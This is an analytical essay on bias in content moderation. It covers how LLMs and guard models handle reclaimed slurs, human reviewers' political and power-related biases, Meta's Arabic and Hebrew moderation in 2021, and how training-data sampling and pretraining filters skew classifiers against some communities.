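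Meta often fails to apply the exception even when it clearly fits. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* covers five posts that the company removed. After the Oversight Board asked about them, Meta said the removals were errors and restored the posts. One was a video about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century Indian revolutionary. "Chamar" is a caste slur that some Dalits have reclaimed. In April 2026 the Board ruled on an Instagram post honouring older lesbian couples in Brazil, and The Advocate quotes its criticism of Meta's "repeated errors" in enforcing the exception. The exception already covered these posts, so rewriting the rule would not have helped the users.

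### How language models judge reclaimed slurs

An LLM could enforce such an exception only if it could tell reclaimed uses from abusive ones. Chance and Chang tested this on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the anti-gay slur in the Pride caption (the f-word in their paper) and the b-word, which targets women. About half the posts came from Twitter and most of the others from DynaHate, a hate speech dataset.

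The posts and labels came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026). Each post had been annotated by at least five members of the community its slur targets. They were asked to assume that the poster belonged to that community and to say whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Chance and Chang merged the first two answers into "reclaimed", treated "neither" as "derogatory" and took the majority vote, which labelled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed.

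They gave the posts to four moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation) and four general LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat). To compare the verdicts with the majority labels they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which the model and the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A model that labeled a random half of the posts as reclaimed would agree with the annotators about 50% of the time and score about 0. A model that also labeled half the posts as reclaimed but agreed with the annotators on 65% would score (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

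Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so the best system did only modestly better than chance and the worst did slightly worse. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right on about 59% of posts. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to their prompts. As a group, the purpose-built moderation systems did no better than the general models.

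WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as a harmful request. This is weak evidence of how well it checks chatbot conversations, its intended job, but a platform that used it to police slurs would remove all reclaimed uses. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, almost always as hate. If Chance and Chang are right that the model's published definition of hate doesn't cover reclaimed use, the model is misapplying an adequate rule.

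The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where almost every kappa was negative. Chance and Chang conclude that Black users bear the heaviest burden, but disagreement among the annotators makes this hard to establish. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several people, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Chance and colleagues found that the alpha for whether a use was reclaimed was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word, the same ranking as in the models' results. If six annotators agree no more often than chance, their majority vote is a poor standard for judging a model. WildGuard's failure doesn't depend on those labels, since it flagged almost everything.

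Some of the difficulty comes from not knowing who wrote a post. Chance and colleagues also asked annotators whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group the slur targets and then if they did not. For the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from the share of annotators who said yes by an average of 0.14 if the author was not Black, but by 0.42 if the author was Black. Perspective therefore scored these posts much as annotators did when they assumed the author was not Black.

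### What definitions in the prompt changed

Chance and Chang then tried a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. They didn't try this on Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, whose policies are fixed in training. To measure the effect they used F1, which combines precision (here, the share of posts a system called reclaimed that the annotators did too) with recall (the share of reclaimed posts it found):

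F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat, whose changed verdicts generally introduced more errors than they corrected. The models' explanations changed too. They had cited features of the post, such as emoji and hashtags, with the short prompt, but repeated the prompt's vocabulary with the long one, whichever the verdict. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the long prompt, became the most distinctive term in their explanations for classifying posts containing the n-word as derogatory.

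The definitions may not account for all of the improvement. The annotators had assumed from the start that the author was an in-group member, but the models received that instruction only in the long prompt. Some of the gain could come from the models now making the same assumption as the annotators. A platform can't safely give its model that instruction, because some authors are outside the group.

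Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but raising the threshold for a violation would have had much the same effect. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop of 0.13 clears only posts that had scored between 0.5 and 0.63. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, and these were the majority, so lowering scores for both groups corrected more verdicts than it made wrong.

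The results for individual slurs give little support for the idea that ShieldGemma had learned to separate reclaimed from derogatory posts even slightly, although the average drop was larger for reclaimed posts. For the n-word the drops were 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word the scores of derogatory posts fell further than those of reclaimed ones. F1 is also easy to raise on this dataset. A program that called every post reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.74. The added statement made ShieldGemma less likely to flag harmless posts, but also more likely to miss abuse.

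These results come from 100 English posts per slur and models from around 2024, so newer models may do better. Some of the errors may come from the labels, in addition to those from converting the systems' outputs to a common form. Annotators found posts that used the f-word as British slang for cigarettes and the b-word for a dog. If they answered "neither" for such a post, the audit counted it as derogatory and marked a system wrong for letting it through.

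Chance and Chang doubt that better definitions would solve the problem and recommend sending posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation needs deliberation and appeals as well as a prompt. Reviewers can help only if they see more than the model does. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that in 2020 Facebook hid comments, profile pictures and accompanying photos from its hate speech reviewers to protect users' privacy. Under those conditions, a reviewer would have read the Pride caption without seeing the march.

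## Human reviewers and the users who report posts

Moderation decisions can be biased even when the rule is fair and reviewers see the whole post. A reviewer's beliefs, a rushed shift or a weak grasp of the post's language may affect the verdict. Other users can also introduce bias through what they report, because reviewers mostly see posts that people or software have flagged.

### Reviewers' own beliefs

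For *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues recruited Americans who had a view on abortion. Two weeks later, in what looked like an unrelated job, the researchers asked them to help clean up a fictitious university discussion forum. In the second of three experiments, 540 people each read 28 comments, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and recommended keeping or deleting each one. They recommended deleting 32.4% of the comments that opposed their own view and 20.6% of those that agreed with it.

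Pro-choice and pro-life participants did not differ significantly in how much they favoured their own side, which harsher comments from one side can't explain. Harsher pro-life comments could otherwise have produced this gap, because pro-choice participants outnumbered pro-life ones by more than four to one. The gap was wider among people whose sense of self was closely tied to the cause. They deleted about 36% of opposing comments and 19% of agreeing ones, compared with 29% and 21% for people with weaker ties.

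Offensiveness had a much larger effect than politics. Participants deleted 47% of the offensive comments and only 6% of the inoffensive ones. They had no training or rulebook and were asked only to find "inappropriate" posts. The experiment therefore shows how people apply a vague rule, and a detailed one might leave less room for their politics.

Real moderators seem to do something similar. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically Biased Moderation Drives Echo Chamber Formation*, studied Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit. They estimated people's political leanings through language processing and network analysis, using removed comments from 1.2 million users. Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, reports that the study covers more than a hundred communities. Çıtak (2024), in *Study reveals Reddit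 moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits*, puts the total at over 600 million comments.

Huang and colleagues found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that went against their own politics. Using a matching method, they also found that a removal discouraged the user from later posting political comments in the same community. In a simulation, biased removals intensified echo chambers.

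Çıtak reports that users average 58 and moderators 62 on a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat). That difference is not itself evidence of bias, since a left-leaning moderator can judge fairly. Huang told Godfrey that biased moderation "is not limited to any one side".

The main difficulty, as with the Twitter suspensions, is that people who disagree with a community may also break its rules more often. Someone arguing against everyone else in a thread may well get angrier, and some users visit a hostile subreddit just to provoke people. The abortion experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose the comments, but its participants weren't real moderators. The two studies are more convincing together than either alone, though the size of the bias on Reddit remains uncertain.

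Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, tried to adjust for differences in how users wrote. They analysed 350,376 posts in Big Issues Debate, a group on the knitting site Ravelry, and used other members' "agree" and "disagree" clicks to identify users with minority views, who were mostly conservatives. They used an older kind of language model to find styles of speech that often drew moderation, such as dismissive exclamations ("le sigh"). At the same level of risky speech, posts by minority-view users had 5.7 times the odds of moderation.

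Shen and colleagues nevertheless call the impact negligible, because the standardised effect size was small (Cohen's *d* of 0.13). That seems too dismissive, because minority-view users still faced a much higher risk of moderation than others, even though moderation was so rare in the group that the difference affected few posts. A better reason for caution is that the adjustment was crude, since one of the "high-risk" styles included both veiled insults and harmless statements such as "i fully agree".

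Moderators also have a personal stake in posts about themselves. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) used 50 neutral comments containing the word "mod", written by ChatGPT and Claude, to test classifiers that modelled removals in different subreddits. For 34% of the subreddits, the classifiers marked more than 80% of these comments for removal. Moderators there may dislike any discussion of themselves. Alternatively, "mod" may have usually appeared in abusive comments, so the classifiers learned to flag the word itself, as they can with a slur.

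### Who reports whom

On the Ravelry forum, moderators judged a post only after another user had flagged it. Shen and colleagues point out that this could produce the difference they found even if the moderators were fair. Fewer people have a reason to flag a rude post that most of the group agrees with, so the moderators may never see it. This fits the complaints of users whose posts had been moderated, most of whom accepted that they had broken a rule but said that others got away with the same behaviour.

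Suppose one reviewer removes 80% of the violations and 5% of the harmless posts they read, whether the author belongs to a majority or a minority. Suppose also that users report 60% of the minority's violations and 20% of its harmless posts, but only 20% of the majority's violations and 5% of its harmless posts.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 60% × 80% = 48% | 20% × 80% = 16% |
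| Harmless posts removed | 20% × 5% = 1% | 5% × 5% = 0.25% |

A harmless post by a member of the minority is four times as likely to be removed as one by a member of the majority. An auditor who checked only the reviewer's decisions would find equal error rates for the two groups and might conclude that nothing was wrong. Replacing the reviewer or training them better would remove the difference only if it eliminated their mistakes or changed which posts they saw.

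A few hostile users could have this effect by reporting every photo from a Pride march, and users who dislike hearing about racism may report posts that describe it. Meta's software finds most of the violations the company acts on before anyone reports them, which should limit the influence of users who report posts there. But in January 2025 Meta decided to wait for a report before acting on less serious violations, which gave those users more influence.

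Reporting a post doesn't guarantee action either. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act, reviewed cases in which platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it overturned 70% of those refusals, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The share was 83% for TikTok and 58% for YouTube, the highest and lowest of the four platforms listed. The posts targeted migrants, Roma communities, religious minorities and LGBTQI+ people, among others. The 70% covers only disputed decisions, so it is not the error rate for all reports. Software may also have made some of the original decisions.

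### Pressure, shortcuts and powerful parties

Reviewers in a hurry introduce bias when they rely on shortcuts that favour some people over others, such as trusting whoever sounds official. Tired reviewers also make more mistakes, but these would not be bias if they fell at random, because each community's harmless posts would face the same added risk.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, looked for such shortcuts in disputes between customers and businesses. They took 100 real disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review site similar to Yelp, where ordinary users vote on contested reviews. They made 1,900 altered versions, each adding or changing one cue, such as a reference to the platform's rules, while keeping the facts the same. The cue was usually in either the customer's review or the merchant's reply.

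The 50 participants, all in China and on average 26 years old, each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from "extremely support the merchant" to "extremely support the consumer". Half worked alone, and the other half also saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. Researchers had written these suggestions, using the verdicts and reasons of Dianping's voters.

Five of the ten cues significantly swayed people who worked alone, always in the merchant's favour. A sixth had an effect only in the group that received suggestions.

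| Cue | Example | People working alone | With "AI" suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | "You can get a full refund" | Favoured the merchant | Weaker effect |
| Threat | "I'm going to complain about you" | Favoured the merchant | Weaker effect |
| Technical language | Jargon about managing a queue | Favoured the merchant | No longer significant |
| Length | Irrelevant details | Favoured the merchant | Weaker effect |
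| Citing a rule | "This is the platform's rule" | Favoured the merchant | Stronger effect |
| Citing a source | A link with no content | No significant effect | Favoured the merchant |

Participants showed the clearest double standard over threats. A threat from either side moved them towards the merchant, and the share choosing "support the merchant" rose by 11.2 percentage points overall. One participant explained that a customer's threat was "more like emotional expressions", while a merchant's was "normal or official". The result for compensation is harder to call a bias, at least when the merchant makes the offer, because a refund is a fair reason to side with the merchant.

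Li and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads encourage these shortcuts, but they put little pressure on participants in their own experiment, advising them to take a break after ten disputes a day. People may therefore defer to the more powerful side even when they have time to think. Rushed reviewers could defer more, but the experiment did not vary the workload, so it did not measure how much more.

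The weaker results also need replication. Among people working alone, only the effects of threats and compensation would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing ten cues at once. In the group with suggestions, the effects of compensation, citing a rule and citing a source would. The paper reports the same test statistic, 4.375, for three comparisons with different effect sizes, so at least some of its numbers are misprints. The participants were ordinary users of review sites, which suits Dianping's voting system but makes it less certain that the results apply to professional moderators elsewhere.

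### When a machine suggests the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion even when there is good reason to doubt it. It matters in moderation because software often flags a post before a person sees it. A reviewer who knows that the software scored the Pride caption as hate speech may look for reasons to agree.

In *Power Echoes*, empty links did not significantly sway people working alone, but they did sway participants who also saw "AI" suggestions. One participant said that citations seemed more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although no AI had checked the links. Another reasoned that a rule must be reliable because the AI had cited it.

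However, the suggestions helped with most of the other cues. In disputes containing a threat, participants who saw the suggestions chose the customer's side 12.1 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. Some said the list of reasons helped them refocus on the facts. Suggestions that criticised one party's argument moved participants towards the customer more than suggestions that only defended the favoured party. Participants didn't follow the "AI" blindly, and one said that it sometimes makes mistakes and lacks empathy.

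This is limited evidence of automation bias. The suggestions always matched the verdict of Dianping's voters, so the experiment did not test whether people would follow a plainly wrong suggestion. No group saw the same advice attributed to a human, so it is hard to tell deference to a machine from a sensible response to good advice. Li and colleagues also claim that moderators rely too heavily on algorithms, but the study they cite is about decisions in the public sector.

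If reviewers do defer to the software, its errors can spread. At Meta, a reviewer who accepts a mistaken flag also adds a mistaken label to the next model's training data. People and software would then agree more often, and the company might take that as a sign of accuracy.

### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta

In May 2021, violence broke out in Israel and the Palestinian territories after protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem. Users complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing Palestinian posts, and the Oversight Board called for an independent examination of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which published its findings as BSR (2022), *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*.

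BSR found that Meta over-moderated and under-moderated content in both Arabic and Hebrew, but it wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and was more likely to leave up Hebrew content that broke the rules. On peak days, cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number, and Meta did not have enough reviewers in either language. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the preceding weeks.

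Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to Arabic-speaking reviewers who did not understand the Palestinian dialect or the local context. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so Hebrew reviewers were much more likely to understand the language and context of the posts they reviewed. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, which added to the imbalance. BSR thought that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian posts, partly because they had been trained on the decisions of reviewers who misunderstood such posts.

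Meta banned praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, which included Hamas, and made no exception for praise of Hamas as the governing authority in Gaza. Palestinians could therefore lose ordinary political posts even when a reviewer understood them and applied the rule correctly, a problem that better staffing would not have solved.

BSR's comparison of Arabic and Hebrew adjusted for the number of speakers, but BSR had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. Wrong removals per user also differ from the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that are removed. If Palestinians posted more about the fighting than Israelis did, they could have had more wrong removals per person even if each harmless post had the same risk of removal. BSR presented poor dialect routing as a possible cause for Meta to investigate, but didn't measure how many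 mistakes it produced.

BSR concluded that the bias was unintentional: apparently neutral policies and practices had affected people differently. It found no evidence that the teams in charge were hostile towards any group. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights organisations welcomed the review but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". Interviews and data that Meta supplied are a limited basis for ruling out intent.

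In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, Meta began sending some Arabic posts to reviewers likely to know the dialect. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) says it expects this to reduce errors, but gives no error rates from before or after the change. It counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented.

Meta dropped BSR's recommendation to measure how much hate speech targets each protected group. BSR had found that Meta's staff did not know some of the languages in which antisemitic posts appeared, including some less widely spoken European ones, and that the company could not tell whether such posts had increased in May 2021. Without counts by target, Meta still can't show whether it misses more hate speech against Jews or against Muslims.

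Public staffing figures would help outsiders find gaps like these. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report their human moderation resources for each official EU language. Earlier transparency reports varied widely in format, and platforms published the first harmonised ones in February 2026, according to the European Commission. But neither Arabic nor Hebrew is an official EU language, so this requirement would not have exposed the shortages of 2021. Even if platforms had to report a single total for Arabic, it would not reveal the dialect problem.

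### Can training and accountability make people fairer?

Human reviewers may judge the same post differently, although a common argument for using them is that a company can train them, ask them for reasons and hold them responsible. In the second abortion experiment, participants who deleted more of the comments they agreed with also tended to delete more of those they opposed (a correlation of 0.53). Some people were stricter than others, so whether a post stayed up would depend partly on who reviewed it. Reviewers who share an identity can also disagree, as the annotators of reclaimed slurs did.

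One advantage of inconsistency is that if reviewers lean in different directions, their biases may partly cancel out across a platform, whereas a single model can repeat the same mistake on every post. Biases are unlikely to cancel out on a subreddit where a handful of like-minded volunteers make every decision.

Training may reduce the problem, and Huang recommends teaching moderators about the harm that biased removals cause, but none of these experiments trained people and then measured their bias again. Clearer rules seem a sensible place to start, since Shen and colleagues found that instructions such as "Behave civilly" left much to the moderator's judgement.

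Accountability has worked in some cases. During the 2021 crisis, a contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid the hashtag from search while people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. Meta began investigating on 11 May and publicly explained the error the next day. The mistake could be traced to a person and a source, but BSR blamed it on a lack of oversight.

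When Meta wrongly removed a user's post, the user could also receive a strike that reduced their account's reach, and BSR found that these strikes remained unless the user appealed. BSR recommended that Meta tell users exactly how a post had broken the rules. Meta says it already does this in the vast majority of cases, and it has stopped prioritising work on the rest.

Governments also report posts, but the public can't see how often Meta removes content under its own rules at a government's request. Meta promised in 2022 to disclose the number of such reports, including those from Israel's State Attorney's Office. In December 2025 it was still developing a reliable way to count the resulting removals.

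## Communities missing from the training data

During the violence of May 2021, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. More often a classifier exists, but its makers trained it on too few posts of some kind. This is usually called "underrepresentation", which can mean at least four different shortages, each leading to different mistakes. The data may contain few posts by members of a community, few examples of hate aimed at them, few harmless posts that mention them, or little text in their language.

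| What the data lack | Likely mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by members of the community | Over-moderation of their ordinary posts | A classifier that has rarely seen a dialect scores a joke about football as abuse |
| Hate aimed at the community | Under-moderation of attacks on it | A classifier trained mostly on racism and sexism leaves up abuse of disabled people |
| Harmless mentions of the community | Over-moderation of anyone who mentions it | "Some people are gay" gets a high toxicity score |
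| Text in the community's language | Mistakes in both directions, or no automated detection at all | Hebrew at Meta in 2021 |

Two of these shortages cause over-moderation, but they can affect different posts. If the training data contains few harmless mentions of gay people, a newspaper article about same-sex marriage can be over-moderated even if nobody gay worked on it. A post in an unfamiliar dialect can get a high score even if it names no group. Both problems can affect the Pride caption.

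Adding the wrong data can make bias worse. Suppose a platform finds that it is failing to catch anti-gay abuse and adds thousands of examples to its training set. The word "gay" now appears in many more toxic posts, so unless the platform also adds harmless posts containing it, the classifier may start to flag the word itself.

### Which targets the datasets cover

*The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 papers, published up to March 2022, that introduced 492 datasets for detecting hateful communication. Race was a named target in 38% of the datasets, gender in 35%, religion in 32%, sexuality in 22% and political affiliation in 19%. Few covered class, disability, age or body image. Another 36% of the datasets named no target.

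A dataset can name a group as a target of hate and still contain few examples of hate against it. Yu and colleagues searched the hateful posts in 15 widely used English datasets for words linked to eleven kinds of target. In a Twitter dataset that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, 33% of the hateful posts contained words about race and 23% words about sexuality, but only 2% contained words about religion. A classifier trained on it would have had very few examples of hate against Muslims or Jews to learn from.

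Only three of the 15 datasets labelled exactly the targets in their makers' definition of hate. Seven mentioned targets in the definition but didn't label which ones each post attacked, so someone using such a dataset can't easily tell which groups it neglects. Some datasets also contained targets that their makers hadn't declared, and a single undeclared category made up as much as 16% of the posts in which the search found a target. Yu and colleagues warn that a classifier meant to detect hate against women could end up detecting opposition to left-wing politics if the two were correlated in the data.

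These counts don't show whether coverage matches the abuse people receive, because Yu and colleagues compared datasets with their makers' stated aims, not with surveys of victims. Matching it would be a doubtful goal anyway, because a small group that receives 1% of all attacks would get 1% of the examples, which may be too few for a classifier to learn from. The word search was also rough. It identified the right target in 21 of the 33 posts the researchers checked, and they couldn't estimate how many targets it missed.

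### How the search for hate distorts the sample

Abusive posts are rare, so collecting them takes a lot of labeling. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At 1%, a team that wanted 1,000 abusive tweets would have to label about 100,000 randomly chosen ones. Many teams therefore search for keywords that tend to turn up abuse. This can cause sampling bias, where a word, topic or author is more closely associated with abuse in the sample than in ordinary use.

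Wiegand and colleagues found an especially clear case in what was then by far the most frequently used dataset for detecting abusive language, a set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had published in 2016. The keywords used to collect the tweets had turned up many sexist ones about women as football commentators, so the words most closely associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer", which are not abusive.

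The researchers trained a classifier on the dataset and gave it 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive.

The same process can affect communities that, unlike football fans, are vulnerable. In another dataset, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In a third dataset, from Facebook, common Arabic personal names such as Azan and Nahid were strongly correlated with abuse. A classifier trained on that data could penalise people for mentioning a friend with one of those names.

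Most of the abuse in the Waseem and Hovy data also came from just three accounts. One wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and the other two wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well on this dataset by recognising three people's usual topics and phrases, without learning much about racism or sexism.

Such a dataset can also lose nearly all its examples of racism if one account's tweets disappear from Twitter. This had probably happened by the time Yu and colleagues analysed their copy. In the version that Wiegand and colleagues had used, 35.3% of the tweets were abusive. Without the roughly 1,930 racist ones, that share would fall to 26.5%, the same as in Yu and colleagues' copy, where a search found almost no hateful tweets about race or religion.

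Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing a classifier on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. They scored classifiers from 0 to 100 by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data scored 80.5 on unseen tweets from the same dataset, but only 53 to 62 on five other datasets. One trained on Wikipedia comments, which were sampled more randomly, scored 85.8 on a separate set of tweets.

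Keyword searches may not be the only cause, since these datasets also came from different websites. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up in which Razo and Kübler tried different sampling methods on a single dataset and concluded that the source of the text mattered more than the sampling method. The survey also describes an attempt to repair the Waseem and Hovy data by limiting each author to 250 toxic tweets and adding toxic tweets from elsewhere. A classifier trained on the revised data did substantially better on an unseen dataset, although this may be because the revised data shared more topics with that dataset.

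### How a harmless word becomes evidence of abuse

Suppose a team trains a classifier on 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. An identity term appears in 30 toxic comments and 20 harmless ones. A simple model can give each word a weight equal to the logarithm of how much more common it is in toxic comments than in harmless ones:

weight = ln[(30 / 1,000) / (20 / 9,000)] = ln 13.5 ≈ 2.6

The model starts from the overall log-odds that a comment is toxic, ln(1,000 / 9,000) ≈ −2.2, and adds the weight of each word. If the other words are neutral, a comment with the identity term has log-odds of about 0.4, or a 60% probability of being toxic. With a probability threshold of 50%, the platform would treat it as a violation.

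Now the team adds 180 harmless comments that use the term:

weight = ln[(30 / 1,000) / (200 / 9,180)] ≈ 0.3

The same comment now has a 13% probability of being toxic, although nobody has changed a label or removed a toxic comment. If the team had instead added 100 abusive comments containing the term, the weight would have risen to about 4.0 and the probability to 87%.

The 180 additions also lower the score of every toxic comment that contains the term. An attack with other hostile words should still score highly, but the model may now miss one that it previously flagged mainly because of the identity term.

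In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw tried this remedy on a real classifier, using 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. As in the example above, "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

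They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the worst-affected terms. They assumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. They also matched the additions by length, because toxic comments tended to be short and their neural network was sensitive to length. If they had added just long passages, the network might have learned only that "gay" is harmless in long texts.

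To test the result, they slotted identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]", which gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then measured how far the false positive rate for each term, FPRₜ, was from the overall rate, and added up the differences:

Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94. A single model can't score above about 50 with about 50 terms, so these totals presumably combine the ten training runs of each model. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to just under 11. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages instead raised the total slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement came from the identity terms and not just from having more data.

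The corresponding total for false negatives also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73, so the remedy didn't make missed abuse more uneven across terms. On ordinary comments, the model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones almost as well as before (AUC of 0.959, down from 0.960).

These results are nearly a decade old, and the test sentences were much simpler than real comments. Garg, Masud and colleagues object that a fixed set of templates may miss biases that the added data introduce. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) used real online comments, in which crowd workers had marked references to identity, to look for subtler biases in public models.

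Other researchers changed the training method instead of the training data. Garg, Masud and colleagues describe a method that reduced false positives on two datasets by penalising the model for relying on identity terms. Another method, which trains a second model to capture the biased associations, also reduced false positives but made the classifier less accurate overall.

Dixon and colleagues' remedy also requires someone to know which words need more training examples. They started from a list of 51 identity terms compiled by hand. The remedy would probably do little for the Pride caption, because the encyclopedia articles it draws on contain few examples of gay men using a slur affectionately.

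### What pretraining filters remove

Developers filter text before using it to pretrain an LLM, often to remove the kinds of words that appear in the Pride caption. Harmless mentions of a community can therefore be scarce even in a very large training set.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of English web pages used to train the language model T5. C4's makers had discarded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list, originally created to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, included "sex", an anti-gay slur and a form of the n-word.

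The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages contained 21% of the text. They were on average more than three times as long as the other pages, which is expected when a single listed word is enough to remove a page. A long history of the gay rights movement is more likely to contain such a word than a short advertisement is.

In a sample of 100,000 pages that the list discarded, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be discarded than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a small sample and judged 22% of the discarded pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. The rest contained the sort of material the list was meant to catch.

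The list also disproportionately removed text in dialects associated with minorities, including African American English, so it reduced writing by minorities as well as writing about them. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American English was still often underrepresented and misrepresented in modern open collections.

Newer filters differ in their effects. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven of them on web pages from 2024 and counted the mentions of named people each removed. A word list like C4's removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among Western women, the filters aimed at harmful text, taken together, removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, so pornography probably explains part of this difference. Three toxicity classifiers also removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions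 of men, but each removed less than 1% of any group's mentions.

Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. One based on pages popular with Reddit users removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. If a developer used both this filter and the word list, women would probably make up a larger share of mentions than before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering makes women less visible therefore holds for filters aimed at harmful text, but not necessarily for a whole pipeline.

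Quality filters are also a poor way to remove abuse. The one based on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Quality filters seem to favour a certain kind of writer. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* tested one on American school newspapers and found that it gave higher scores to those from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and urban areas. Its scores didn't match factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

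Filtering training data may remove some slang. *SLAyiNG* (2025) measured how well a small language model predicted sentences containing queer slang, and compared the results with the scores that the filters in its training pipeline gave those sentences. The model was better at predicting terms with higher quality scores, but its performance had no significant relationship with toxicity scores. The paper suggests that quality filters, rather than toxicity classifiers, may have removed the slang. Alternatively, sentences with high quality scores may be more conventional and therefore easier to predict regardless of filtering.

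Stranisci and Hardmeier cite an experiment by Longpre and colleagues (2024), in which removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity. A developer who deletes abuse to make a chatbot safer may therefore make it worse at moderation. But the experiment tested toxicity in general, so it doesn't show whether the filters cause bias against a particular community. To find out, someone would need to train otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text and compare their mistakes about that community.

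Outsiders can rarely do this for the models that platforms use. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, didn't mention whether or how the developers had filtered harmful text.

### When the guard model repeats the filter's mistakes

A community could be disadvantaged twice if a filter removes harmless writing about it from the pretraining data and a guard model later flags similar posts. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* by running four pretraining filters and three guard models on the same sentences from the web.

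The word list and all three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. For Llama Guard 3, the rates were 38.1% and 21.5%. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and said they would keep 88.5% of those a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guard model had flagged.

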